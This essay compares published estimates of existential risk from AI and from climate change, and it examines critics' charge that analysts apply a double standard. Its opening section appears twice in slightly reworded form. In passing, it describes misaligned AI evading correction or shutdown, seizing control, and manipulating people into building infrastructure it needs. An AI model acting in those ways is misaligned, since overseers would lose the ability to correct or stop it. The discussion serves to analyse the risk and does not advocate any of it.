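# Ranking AI risk above climate risk: the dispute over evidence, extinction and uncertainty

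## What is being ranked: the estimates and the terms

Researchers list both artificial intelligence and climate change as threats to humanity as a whole, but disagree about which to rank higher. Catastrophic-risk analysts, the people and organisations that estimate and compare such threats, usually give AI a far higher chance than climate change of ending humanity. Critics find this perverse because warming is already being measured, whereas nobody has observed a catastrophe of that kind caused by AI.

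Climate risk comes from greenhouse gases, chiefly carbon dioxide from burning fossil fuels, which trap heat and worsen heatwaves, floods, droughts and crop losses. The AI risk that analysts discuss most comes from misaligned AI, meaning a system that pursues aims its makers and users did not intend. They worry that such a system, once it could outthink people, might get past every attempt to correct it or switch it off.

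### The numbers in dispute

The best-known figures come from Toby Ord, a moral philosopher at Oxford, whose book *The Precipice* (2020) includes a table of estimates for the next hundred years. He discussed the table on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on which careers do the most good (*#72*, Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020). The nonprofit's own guesses for climate, in its undated profile *Climate change*, are much lower. Michael Aird's database of such estimates, last updated in May 2020, includes an older pair of figures that Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong produced for the Global Challenges Foundation in 2015.

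| Estimate | Date | Outcome and period | Figure | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord on climate, in Wiblin and colleagues | 2020 | Existential catastrophe within 100 years | About 1 in 1,000 | "about one in a thousand over the century" |
| Ord on AI, in Wiblin and colleagues | 2020 | Existential catastrophe within 100 years | About 1 in 10 | "lost control of the future in a negative way" |
| Ord on climate as a cause of other dangers, in Wiblin and colleagues | 2020 | Fall in total existential risk if climate were no issue for a century | 0.1 to 1 percentage point | "between about 0.1% and 1%" |
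| 80,000 Hours, direct climate risk | Undated | Extinction through heat, sea level or crop failure; no period stated | Under 1 in 1,000,000 | "less than a 1 in 1,000,000 chance" |
| 80,000 Hours, indirect climate risk | Undated | Climate's contribution to other existential risks; no period stated | About 1 in 10,000 | "something like 1 in 10,000" |
| Pamlin and Armstrong on climate, in Aird | 2015 | Extinction, or collapse without recovery, within 100 years | 1 in 10,000 | "infinite impact" |
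| Pamlin and Armstrong on AI, in Aird | 2015 | The same | 0 to 10% | "infinite impact" |

Ord's estimates for AI and climate risk differ by a factor of 100. Comparing his AI estimate with the 80,000 Hours figure for direct climate risk gives a factor of at least 100,000, but the two measure different things, because Ord's estimate includes outcomes in which people survive and the 80,000 Hours figure does not.

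Each estimate rests on very little calculation. Ord reaches 1 in 10 for AI by multiplying two judgements: a 50% chance that people build something more intelligent than humanity this century, and a 20% chance that humanity then fails to keep control of its future. His climate figure of 1 in 1,000 has no comparable steps. He told Wiblin and colleagues that he knew of no plausible mechanism by which warming could wipe out humanity, and that the figure is mainly an allowance for the models being wrong. For indirect risk, 80,000 Hours start from their own one-in-a-million guess and suppose that climate's contribution to other dangers is at most a few orders of magnitude (factors of ten) larger, which gives 1 in 10,000.

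In *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, Michael Aird quotes the caption to Ord's table, where Ord writes that each figure "could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower". That puts the climate risk between about 1 in 3,000 and 1 in 330, and the AI risk between about 1 in 30 and 3 in 10. Even the lowest AI figure is about eleven times the highest climate figure. Aird thought a factor of 3 surprisingly precise for this subject, and that seems right, but the errors would have to exceed a combined factor of 100 to reverse the ranking.

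The risk-factor estimate in the table narrows the gap between AI and climate risk more than any plausible error in the headline numbers would. At its upper end, removing climate change would cut total existential risk by one percentage point, which is still only a tenth of Ord's 1 in 10 figure for AI. But part of that percentage point may be AI risk that climate change adds. Ord suggested to Wiblin and colleagues that the strain climate change puts on governments might raise the largest dangers, such as AI, by something like a tenth, which would add one percentage point to his AI figure. The two columns therefore overlap, and adding them would count some of the risk twice.

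Almost four years after the book, Ord judged in *The Precipice Revisited* that existential risk from climate change had fallen, though he gave no new number. His reasons were that emissions are heading for the lower middle of the range once feared and that scientists have narrowed their estimates of how strongly the climate responds. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025), a review of the academic literature, reports that William MacAskill, another Oxford philosopher, drew on research by John Halstead to conclude in 2022 that the direct extinction risk from climate change looks very low.

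These sources are connected. Ord had been a trustee of 80,000 Hours since its foundation, and 80,000 Hours thanks Halstead for comments on its climate profile and recommends his report to readers. Aird warns that the estimates in his database "are unlikely to be very independent" for similar reasons. Three similar judgements from this group are therefore considerably weaker evidence than three independent ones.

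### Extinction, existential catastrophe, global catastrophe

Extinction risk is the probability that every human dies within a stated period. Extinction is an extremely high bar because, according to ÓhÉigeartaigh, a catastrophe would have to kill virtually all humans in every environment they inhabit and leave any survivors unable to sustain themselves or reproduce.

Existential risk is wider than extinction risk because it is the probability of extinction or any other permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* reproduces Ord's definition, which covers extinction, an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation and an inescapable dystopia. Ord dates a catastrophe to the moment when nobody can prevent it any longer, so if this century's emissions made a catastrophe three centuries from now unavoidable, it would count towards this century's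 figure.

Global catastrophic risk is the probability of a disaster that may fall far short of extinction, but definitions of such a disaster vary. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites one threshold of 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of damage, and another, from the Global Challenges Foundation, of the deaths of 10% of the world's population. In *Climate Endgame*, a 2022 paper on worst-case warming, Luke Kemp and colleagues use markers of 10% and 25% of the population, which they admit are partly arbitrary. With about 8 billion people alive, the thresholds range from 10 million to 2 billion deaths. *The existential risk space of climate change* notes that some scholars treat existential risk as a subset of global catastrophic risk, while others treat the terms as synonyms.

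People, including experts, often use these terms interchangeably. When Wiblin read Ord's table aloud, he introduced it as the chance of "human extinction", and Ord broadened this in his reply to include irrevocable collapse and points of no return. ÓhÉigeartaigh's review describes Ord's 1 in 10 as the likelihood of extinction from AI, which is narrower than what Ord estimated.

Suppose warming sets off famines and wars, most people die, and the survivors farm for the next hundred thousand years and never rebuild industry. The probability of this scenario counts toward a climate risk estimate under the second definition, but not under the first, because people are still alive.

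Some invented numbers make the size of the effect plain. Say there is a 1 in 100 chance of a climate-driven collapse this century. Say that, given a collapse, there is a 1 in 10 chance that industry never returns and a 1 in 1,000 chance that everyone dies. Then:

- the chance of a global catastrophe is 1 in 100;
- the chance of an existential catastrophe is about 1 in 1,000;
- the chance of extinction is 1 in 100,000.

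The same beliefs about the climate have produced three figures that span a factor of a thousand. Two analysts could therefore cite the first and the last against each other without disagreeing.

The middle figure depends mostly on the assumption about recovery, which is disputed. 80,000 Hours point out that a very bad climate outcome probably means people have burned through the fossil fuels, so survivors of a later collapse would lack the dense, accessible energy that helped build industry the first time. Wiblin raised a related worry with Ord. If a hotter Earth could never feed more than a billion people, there might be too few researchers and factories for humanity to advance beyond some level. Ord answered that the world once held a billion people and grew from there, and that survivors would keep much of today's knowledge and have a great deal of time. He conceded that a small enough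 population would be stuck, since ten people could not get to space. Anyone who finds Wiblin's worry more convincing than Ord's answer should hold a higher existential figure for climate, without changing the extinction figure.

The wider definition also raises the AI number. "Lost control of the future" covers worlds in which humans survive but machines run things for other ends, and Ord doesn't say how much of the 1 in 10 involves everyone dying. It is also unclear which AI dangers the figure includes. Aird lists five candidates, among them systems that ignore their operators' wishes, systems that faithfully serve a malicious operator, and systems that destabilise nuclear strategy as a side effect of doing their job. Ord mostly discusses an AI system seizing control but also mentions deliberate misuse, and Aird could not tell whether the number covers misuse. The 100-to-1 ratio therefore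 quite possibly compares a loosely defined category with a more tightly defined one.

### Three different rankings

"Which is the greater risk?" has at least three answers, depending on what the speaker wants to order.

One way to rank dangers is by the strength of the evidence that they do harm. Climate change ranks far above AI catastrophe by this measure, and I know of no serious analyst who denies it.

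## What is being ranked: the estimates and the terms

Researchers disagree about whether artificial intelligence or climate change is the greater threat to humanity as a whole. Catastrophic-risk analysts, the people and organisations that estimate and compare such threats, usually give AI a far higher chance of ending humanity. Critics find this perverse because warming is already under way and being measured, whereas nobody has observed AI cause a catastrophe on that scale.

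The climate danger comes from greenhouse gases, chiefly carbon dioxide from burning fossil fuels, which trap heat and worsen heatwaves, floods, droughts and crop losses. The AI danger analysts discuss most comes from misaligned AI, a system that pursues aims its makers and users did not intend. They worry that such a system, once it could outthink people, might evade every attempt to correct it or switch it off.

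### The numbers in dispute

The best-known figures come from Toby Ord, a moral philosopher at Oxford, whose book *The Precipice* (2020) contains a table of estimates for the next hundred years. Ord discussed the table in *#72* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), an episode of the podcast run by 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on which careers do the most good. The organisation's undated profile *Climate change* gives its own guesses for climate, which are much lower. Michael Aird's database of such estimates, last updated in May 2020, includes an older pair that Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong published in 2015.

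| Estimate | Date | Outcome and period | Figure | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord on climate, in Wiblin and colleagues | 2020 | Existential catastrophe within 100 years | About 1 in 1,000 | "about one in a thousand over the century" |
| Ord on AI, in Wiblin and colleagues | 2020 | Existential catastrophe within 100 years | About 1 in 10 | "lost control of the future in a negative way" |
| Ord on climate as a cause of other dangers, in Wiblin and colleagues | 2020 | Fall in total existential risk if climate were no issue for a century | 0.1 to 1 percentage point | "between about 0.1% and 1%" |
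| 80,000 Hours, direct climate risk | Undated | Extinction through the effects of warming itself; no period stated | Under 1 in 1,000,000 | "less than a 1 in 1,000,000 chance" |
| 80,000 Hours, indirect climate risk | Undated | Climate's contribution to other existential risks; no period stated | About 1 in 10,000 | "something like 1 in 10,000" |
| Pamlin and Armstrong on climate, in Aird | 2015 | Extinction, or collapse without recovery, within 100 years | 1 in 10,000 | "infinite impact" |
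| Pamlin and Armstrong on AI, in Aird | 2015 | Extinction, or collapse without recovery, within 100 years | 0 to 10% | "infinite impact" |

Ord's estimates of AI risk and climate risk differ by a factor of 100. Comparing Ord's AI estimate with the 80,000 Hours figure for direct climate risk gives a factor of at least 100,000, but those two figures measure different things, because Ord's includes some outcomes in which people survive.

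None of these numbers rests on much calculation. Ord reaches 1 in 10 for AI by multiplying two judgements: a 50% chance that people build something more intelligent than humanity this century, and a 20% chance that humanity then loses control of its future. His 1 in 1,000 for climate has no comparable steps. He told Wiblin and colleagues that he knew of no effect of warming that could plausibly wipe out humanity, and that the figure is mainly an allowance for the models being wrong. For indirect risk, 80,000 Hours start from their own one-in-a-million guess and suppose that climate's contribution to other dangers is at most a few factors of ten larger, which gives them 1 in 10,000.

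In the caption to his table, quoted in Michael Aird's *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, Ord writes that each figure "could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower". That gives a range of about 1 in 3,000 to 1 in 330 for climate and about 1 in 30 to 3 in 10 for AI. Even the lowest AI figure is about eleven times the highest climate figure. Aird thought a factor of 3 was surprisingly precise for this subject, and that seems right. Still, the errors would have to exceed a combined factor of 100 to reverse the ranking.

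Ord's estimate of climate change as a cause of other dangers narrows the gap about as much. The upper end of that estimate is that removing climate change would cut total existential risk by one percentage point, a tenth of the figure for AI. But part of that point may be AI risk. Ord suggested in the same interview that the strain climate change puts on governments might raise the largest dangers, such as AI, by something like a tenth, and a tenth of AI's 1 in 10 is one percentage point. Adding the climate and AI figures could therefore count some of the same risk twice.

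In *The Precipice Revisited*, almost four years after the book, Ord judged that existential risk from climate had fallen because emissions are heading for the lower part of the range once feared and scientists have narrowed their estimates of how strongly the climate responds. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of the academic literature by ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025), reports that William MacAskill, another Oxford philosopher, drew on research by John Halstead to conclude in 2022 that the direct extinction risk looks very low.

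These people rely on one another's work. Ord had been a trustee of 80,000 Hours since its foundation, and 80,000 Hours thank Halstead for comments on the climate profile and recommend his report to readers. Aird warns that the estimates in his database "are unlikely to be very independent" for this kind of reason. Several similar judgements from one circle are much weaker evidence than the same number of judgements from people who don't know one another.

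### Extinction, existential catastrophe, global catastrophe

Extinction risk is the probability that every human dies within a stated period. As ÓhÉigeartaigh explains, to cause extinction, a catastrophe would have to kill virtually all humans in every environment they inhabit and leave any survivors unable to sustain themselves or reproduce.

Existential risk is the probability of extinction or of any other permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential. Ord includes extinction, a collapse from which civilisation never recovers, and an inescapable dystopia. He dates a catastrophe to the point when nobody can prevent it any longer. If this century's emissions made a catastrophe three centuries from now unavoidable, it would count towards this century's figure.

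Global catastrophic risk is the probability of a disaster that may fall far short of extinction, and the threshold depends on the author. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites two thresholds: 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of damage, and the Global Challenges Foundation's threshold of the death of 10% of the world's population. In *Climate Endgame*, a 2022 paper on worst-case warming, Luke Kemp and colleagues use 10% and 25%, and admit that these markers are partly arbitrary. With about 8 billion people alive, the thresholds range from 10 million to 2 billion deaths. According to *The existential risk space of climate change*, some scholars treat existential risks as a subset of global catastrophic risks, while others treat the terms as synonyms.

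Experts switch between these meanings too. When Wiblin read Ord's table aloud, he introduced it as the chance of "human extinction", and Ord widened this in his reply to include irrevocable collapse and points of no return. ÓhÉigeartaigh describes Ord's 1 in 10 as a likelihood of extinction from AI, which is narrower than what Ord estimated.

An estimate of climate risk depends on whether it measures extinction risk or existential risk. Suppose warming sets off famines and wars that kill most people, and the survivors farm for the next hundred thousand years without rebuilding industry. An estimate of existential risk counts this collapse in full, but an estimate of extinction risk excludes it because people are still alive.

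Some invented numbers show the size of the effect. Say there is a 1 in 100 chance of a climate-driven collapse this century. Say that, given a collapse, there is a 1 in 10 chance that industry never returns and a 1 in 1,000 chance that everyone dies. Then:

- the chance of a global catastrophe is 1 in 100;
- the chance of an existential catastrophe is about 1 in 1,000;
- the chance of extinction is 1 in 100,000.

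A single set of beliefs about the climate has produced figures that span a factor of a thousand. Two analysts could therefore cite figures from opposite ends of that range while holding the same beliefs.

The existential figure depends heavily on what one assumes about recovery, and people disagree about that. 80,000 Hours point out that a very bad climate outcome probably means people have burned through the fossil fuels, so survivors of a later collapse would lack a dense, accessible source of energy for rebuilding. Wiblin put a related worry to Ord that if a hotter Earth could never hold more than a billion people, humanity might never have enough researchers and factories to advance beyond some level. Ord answered that the world did once hold a billion people and grew from there, and that survivors would keep much of today's knowledge and have a great deal of time. He conceded that Wiblin's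 argument must work at some population size, such as ten people. Anyone who finds Wiblin's worry more convincing than Ord's answer should give climate a higher existential figure but leave the extinction figure unchanged.

The wider definition also raises the AI estimate. Losing control of the future includes worlds in which humans survive but machines are in charge and pursue other ends, and the 1 in 10 figure does not separate those worlds from the ones in which everyone dies. It is also unclear which AI dangers the figure includes. Aird lists five candidates, including systems that ignore their operators' wishes, systems that obey a malicious operator, and systems that destabilise nuclear strategy as a side effect of doing their job. Ord mostly discusses an AI system seizing control, but he also mentions deliberate misuse, and Aird could not tell whether the figure covers it.

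### Three different rankings

Someone who asks whether AI or climate change is the greater risk may want any of three orderings.

One way to rank the risks is by the strength of evidence that harm occurs. Climate change is far ahead here, and analysts who worry more about AI accept this. 80,000 Hours write that climate change "will be hugely destructive" and that the poorest will suffer most. Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (2025) covers catastrophic climate change under the heading "Risk 1" and cites damage already visible, such as coral reefs that have passed their tipping point, but the heading does not indicate a probability of extinction.

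Risks can also be ranked by their probability of causing extinction, or existential catastrophe, the wider term some people prefer. Ord's table gives these probabilities, and AI ranks first by this measure.

The last ordering ranks risks by where an extra unit of effort does most good. 80,000 Hours judge this by combining a problem's scale with its neglectedness (how little attention it already gets) and its solvability. They rate climate change as more solvable than many other global dangers, since emissions give a clear measure of success, and as far less neglected, since much more money already goes to it. Ord's estimates bear only on scale, as Aird notes, so they cannot determine this ordering without further premises. A person could accept every number in the table and still work on climate, reasoning that people know how to cut emissions but not how to make a superhuman machine safe.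 80,000 Hours can also advise most of their readers to work on something else while holding that society should do far more about climate, because the advice is about what one more person should do given existing spending.

Much of the dispute over double standards comes from switching between these rankings. Critics point to the evidence of harm, analysts respond with a probability of extinction, and funders treat both as advice about what to fund.

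### What the IPCC assesses

Much of the evidence on climate risk reaches the public through the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. The IPCC reviews published studies rather than running experiments, summarizes what they support, and states how certain each main finding is.

Reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) use two scales to describe uncertainty. Confidence, rated from very low to very high, reflects how much evidence there is and how consistent it is. Likelihood is the probability of an outcome, and "likely" means a probability of at least about two in three.

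Climate sensitivity is the eventual warming from a doubling of atmospheric carbon dioxide, and for about forty years the accepted range was 1.5°C to 4.5°C. Ord notes that the IPCC called this range only "likely". A third of the probability lay outside it, and if half of that lay above, there was about a 1 in 6 chance of a sensitivity higher than 4.5°C. A reader who thought the range covered every possibility would have missed the high values, which matter most for existential risk. The IPCC's Sixth Assessment Report narrowed the likely range to 2.5°C to 4°C and gave a 95% chance that sensitivity is below 5°C.

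The IPCC applies these labels to physical changes and to their effects on people and ecosystems. For instance, 80,000 Hours quotes a passage from the Sixth Assessment Report that links climate change to the onset of unrest within states with "high agreement, medium evidence". Kemp (2023) lists the five "reasons for concern" under which the IPCC groups its findings: threatened ecosystems, extreme weather, the distribution of impacts, total damage, and large abrupt changes such as the loss of an ice sheet. Human extinction is not among them. High confidence in an IPCC finding therefore supports ranking climate risk high by evidence, but does not translate into a probability such as 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 1,000,000.

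80,000 Hours infers its low figure partly from a lack of contrary evidence, writing that "nothing in the IPCC's report suggests that civilisation will be destroyed". The strength of that inference depends on how thoroughly scientists have studied the worst cases, which Kemp and colleagues argue are underexplored.

### In what sense AI risk is speculative

Critics call AI catastrophe speculative, and taken literally the word is fair. No AI system has killed a large share of humanity or taken control from it, and the argument for the danger depends on a causal chain with steps that nobody has tested. People would have to build systems that outperform them at nearly everything, fail to give those systems the aims they intended, and then fail to notice or stop what followed. The result would also have to be permanent. Researchers can examine some of the early steps in existing systems, but they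 cannot test the last ones by experiment.

A risk is speculative when the available evidence gives only a poor idea of its probability, so a speculative risk may be large or small. Ord says that one of the big challenges of existential risk is "that it is speculative", and contrasts it with an asteroid visibly on course for the Earth. Human extinction through climate change is also speculative, since it has never happened and Ord's figure for it is based mainly on mechanisms that nobody has identified. Unlike AI catastrophe, though, climate change has a long record of harm short of extinction.

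The figures are therefore personal judgements. A measured frequency requires cases to count. Astronomers can count asteroids, and Ord reports a probability of about 1 in 1.5 million that one at least 10 kilometres across will hit Earth in an average century, but whether humanity would survive the impact is still a matter of opinion. ÓhÉigeartaigh observes that for unprecedented developments researchers must rely mainly on experts' subjective judgement, and that it is reasonable to see an element of guesswork in Ord's numbers. Ord told Wiblin and Koehler that he had tried to "cordon off" these subjective estimates from the scientific ones elsewhere in the book, and that readers of his chapters need not accept them. He gave them because "serious risk" could mean one in a million to one reader and one in ten to another.

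Ord also allows for how he expects people to respond. He puts the total existential risk this century at 1 in 6, but at about 1 in 3 if humanity goes on mostly ignoring the risks. In his 1 in 10 estimate for AI, he already assumes that signs of danger will prompt some action.

The estimates in Aird's database vary widely. For AI they range from 0.05%, James Fodor's figure for one pathway only, to 50%. In a 2014 interview, Armstrong gave a 33 to 50% chance that humanity would not survive AI, and a year later he and Pamlin gave the range of 0 to 10% in the table above. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, put the expected loss from failing to align AI at about 10% and added, "I made up 10%, it's kind of a random number." On climate, Aird tentatively read a 2016 profile by Roman Duda for 80,000 Hours as implying a loss of roughly 0.1 to 2% of humanity's future potential from extreme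 warming. That is 10 to 200 times the organisation's later figure for indirect risk. The questions differed a little each time, and Aird often could not establish exactly what an estimator had meant.

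## The view that climate change should rank above AI

Critics of Ord's ranking accuse him, and the analysts who agree with him, of a double standard. As a numbered argument, the charge goes:

1. When two dangers compete for attention and money, priority should go to the one with the better evidence.
2. A large science assesses the harm from climate change, and observations have repeatedly tested its forecasts.
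3. The case for catastrophe from AI depends on an argument whose decisive steps nobody has tested.
4. Leading analysts nevertheless score AI about a hundred times higher than climate change.
5. So they apply a strict standard of proof to climate change and a lax one to AI.

The charge is hardest to answer when climate change and AI are compared as extinction risks. Ord scored climate low largely because he found no plausible mechanism for extinction, yet for AI he accepted a mechanism that nobody has observed either. A critic can fairly ask why a path from crop failure through mass migration to nuclear war must be traced all the way to extinction before it counts for much, when a path through superhuman machines need not be. To answer, an analyst has to name a difference between the two paths that justifies treating them differently.

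### Who makes the charge

The argument comes from several writers, who disagree about which premise matters most. Émile P. Torres, a philosopher who spent several months as a visiting scholar at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, quoted Ord's two figures in *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”*, a 2021 essay for the magazine Current Affairs. But Torres's main target was longtermism, the view that the very far future matters most morally. The essay uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's calculation that 10²³ people could live if humanity settled the surrounding cluster of galaxies. Torres argues that a longtermist should therefore prefer helping 0.00000000001% of them, which is 10 billion people, to lifting a billion living people out of extreme poverty. By the same arithmetic, a climate disaster that killed billions would matter little if the survivors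 could rebuild. Torres quotes Bostrom's description of a recoverable collapse as "a giant massacre for man, a small misstep for mankind".

Torres objects more to what the ranking measures than to its numbers. Torres accepts that a runaway greenhouse effect, which probably happened on Venus, is unlikely on Earth. Even if every figure in Ord's table were correct, Torres would still object to using the table to decide who gets help.

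A year later, in *What "longtermism" gets wrong about climate change* (2022), Torres also attacked the judgements behind the numbers. *Longtermists are an existential risk* (2022), a blog post that reproduces long passages of Torres's article, quotes a climate scientist who called MacAskill's guess that farming could survive fifteen degrees of warming "complete nonsense". A reader commenting on the original article objected, with some justification, to its claim that 80,000 Hours and similar writers paint a "rosy picture" of the climate crisis. The comment quoted their warnings of destabilised societies and millions in poverty.

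Adam Becker, a science journalist trained in astrophysics, makes a broader case in his book *More Everything Forever* (2025). Del Río Rodríguez's critical summary of one chapter, *More Everything Forever—a new book critique of EA*, quotes Becker's view that Ord and MacAskill are "out of step" with mainstream science on extreme warming, partly because they fail to imagine how it could interact with other dangers. Becker also draws on the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who faults surveys about AI risk for undefined terms, unrepresentative samples and probabilities that lack the kind of empirical basis climate science has. Del Río Rodríguez checked Becker's notes and found that one offered as support for the claim about mainstream science cites a philosopher's book review and another cites Torres's 2022 article, so Becker and Torres are not independent sources on that point.

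In *Adam Becker Takes Aim at Silicon Valley Nonsense*, an interview with Hendrix (2025), Becker also argued that people already have most of the technology they need to deal with climate change but lack political agreement, so even a superintelligent machine could solve the problem only by taking over the world. This argument is relevant to what to fund, but not to the probability of extinction.

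### The case from AI researchers

In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a 2023 essay for the magazine Noema, the AI researchers Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two colleagues call extinction by a rogue AI "extremely unlikely" and dependent on "dubious assumptions". They argue that one species wipes out another by competing for resources, hunting, or altering the climate or habitat, and that AI currently does none of these. AI also depends on people for its electricity, chips and cables, so a superintelligent system would have reason to keep people alive. Before it could do without them, industry would have to automate mining, shipping, power stations and chip factories, and the researchers think people could notice the danger and intervene at each step.

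The essay's remarks about how easily AI models go wrong are out of date, but the argument about checkpoints doesn't depend on them. It does depend on people recognising a checkpoint when they reach one and agreeing to stop there. Richards and colleagues consider the possibility that a superintelligent system might manipulate people into building what it needs, and recommend public education and software like that used against email scams. These seem weak defences against a system that is assumed to outthink everyone it deals with.

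They also compare worry about AI extinction to Pascal's wager, the argument that belief in God is rational because hell would be infinitely bad, however unlikely God is to exist. An infinite loss multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite, so a danger defined this way outranks every other. The comparison works against people who accept that the probability is tiny, but Ord puts it at 1 in 10.

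Richards and colleagues give an example of sensible priorities that conflicts with premise 1. They write that asteroid strikes have happened before, yet societies spend little on preventing them because a strike is improbable. The evidence about asteroids is excellent, and it supports a low ranking. So Richards and colleagues rank dangers by probability, as Ord does, but disagree with him about what the probability is. They support some research on extinction from AI but deny that the risk should be a global priority alongside climate change, nuclear war and pandemics.

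### The comparison with prophecy

Several critics compare the warnings about AI to religion. Torres calls longtermism a secular religion in which a friendly superintelligence brings salvation, and Becker told Hendrix that Silicon Valley's ideas about the future come partly from Christian beliefs about the end of the world. *Big bang, low bar*, which replies to such critics, quotes a 2023 Washington Post article in which some of them say the claims "sound closer to a religion than research".

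A resemblance to religion shows little by itself, because a true warning of disaster might also sound like a sermon. The comparison is stronger when it concerns track records. People have predicted the end of the world many times and have always been wrong, so a new prediction deserves belief only if something sets it apart from the failures. Climate models dating back to the 1970s forecast warming that was later measured. AI research, however, has a history of overpromising, and disappointed funders pulled back in the 1970s and again around 1990, in slumps that researchers call AI winters. On this reasoning, the AI forecasts deserve no more belief than the failed predictions of the end of the world.

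However, people would see an unbroken run of failed extinction predictions no matter how dangerous their situation was, because nobody would survive to look back on a correct one. The old AI forecasts also failed mostly because they were too early. Machines now do much of what those researchers promised, so the missed dates are better evidence about timing than about danger. Climate models have a good record of forecasting temperature, but that record is no reason to trust a forecast of extinction or a denial of one.

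### Four separate claims

Critics tend to make four claims together: analysts score climate risk too low, they score AI risk too high, they apply an inconsistent standard of proof, and money or social ties explain their ranking. Any of these could be true while the others are false.

Becker and Torres claim that climate risk is scored too low, which is a claim about the Earth and human societies. *Climate Endgame*, by Kemp and colleagues, gives them some support by arguing that scientists have neglected the worst cases. If Ord's AI figure is right, the true climate figure would have to be above 1 in 10 to reverse his ranking.

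The claim that AI risk is scored too high comes mainly from Richards and colleagues and from Becker. If Ord's climate figure is right, the AI figure would have to fall below 1 in 1,000 for climate change to rank higher. If instead the climate figure is ten times too low and the AI figure ten times too high, the two risks tie at 1 in 100.

Better records of present harm would probably not settle the dispute over the AI figure. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break down what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast said about AI into premises, then compared 9,182 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic conclusions about existential risk. In 82% of the pairs, the two conclusions were inconsistent with each other. The disagreements came mainly from forecasts and beliefs about causes, and rarely from current facts. Yann LeCun, an optimist, and Roman Yampolskiy,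 a pessimist, both treat extinction as unacceptable and agree about what the technology can do now, but they disagree about how fast it will improve and whether people could recover from a failure. The guests on one podcast are a narrow sample, though.

The numbered argument supports only the charge of inconsistency, which does not by itself give critics grounds to rank climate change above AI as a cause of extinction. If analysts counted only demonstrated mechanisms of extinction for each risk, both figures would fall to almost nothing. If they counted any plausible chain of events for each, the climate figure would rise, perhaps a good deal, but the AI figure would stay the same. Climate change would rank above AI only if this more generous standard raised its figure a hundredfold. Premise 1 does put climate change first, but only in the ranking by evidence of harm.

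### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present problems

Many critics add that ranking AI risk above climate risk does damage whether or not the ranking is correct. Richards and colleagues argue that attention is finite and legislatures pass only so many laws a year, so making AI extinction a global priority would probably draw attention away from climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and migration crises. Most versions of this complaint are about attention drawn away from AI's present harms, such as biased decisions, surveillance and misinformation.

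Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, restated the complaint as a formal argument. One premise is that talk about extinction has four effects: more hype and investment, tech executives dominating policy debates, companies steering discussion towards future risks, and politicians legislating for the future. The other is that these effects distract from present harms. The philosophers then ask whether each effect exists, whether talk of extinction caused it, and whether it would distract anyone. They accept that funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but find no evidence that fear of extinction was the cause. The success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the fear. Extra investment could also pay for work on present harms. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute,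 which campaigns on AI's extreme risks, but readers can easily check the reasoning themselves.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) provides direct evidence from three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants saw five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, others saw five about its immediate harms or five about its benefits, and a control group saw none. Everyone then rated the dangers. The headlines about the threat to humanity made people rate AI as more capable of causing catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but did not consistently reduce their concern about immediate harms. Throughout, participants worried more about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

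One result did suggest that reading about extinction distracts people from immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for multiple comparisons (p = 0.051), and it did not recur in the third and largest experiment.

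These experiments measured opinions just after people had read a few headlines. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating AI as human, accepts them as evidence against distraction in individuals but treats its effect on institutions, including funding, expertise and regulation, as an open question. In 2023, when talk of extinction was at its loudest, governments and funders addressed both more immediate harms and extreme dangers. President Biden's executive order on AI that October, since revoked, covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. In August the Ford Foundation awarded the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years, up from $570,000 over five years in 2021. But three of the four sessions on risk at Britain's AI Safety Summit that November dealt with extreme dangers. None of this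 shows whether AI has taken money or attention from climate change, which is the version of the complaint that matters most for the ranking.

### What a motive can show

The fourth claim is about why analysts believe what they do. Jaan Tallinn, the Skype co-founder, has said climate change is not an existential risk without a runaway scenario. Torres notes that Tallinn had a fortune of about $900 million and gave large sums to Bostrom's institute at Oxford. Torres thinks Tallinn's philosophy explains his view better than his wealth does, but adds that the philosophy appeals to rich people because it gives them an excuse not to worry much about poverty and warming. Becker told Takver (2026), in *Tech Billionaires’ AI Space Empire Fantasies*, that tech leaders practise an "insidious form of climate denial" by treating warming as something to fix after they have built a superintelligent machine.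 He also repeated the astronomer Lucianne Walkowicz's suggestion that billionaires like to talk about asteroids because nobody can blame them for an asteroid.

Some of this evidence concerns a different belief, that advanced AI will solve climate change. Becker's main examples, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google, have both said this. That belief is a reason to build AI faster, whereas someone who expects AI to destroy humanity has a reason to slow it down. Tallinn does connect the two ideas, since he thinks that getting AI right would make every other risk easier to manage. Del Río Rodríguez points out that the philosophers Ord and MacAskill give away a large share of their incomes, which makes simple greed a poor explanation for their views. Donors could still have influenced the field by choosing whose research to fund, even if everyone in it was sincere.

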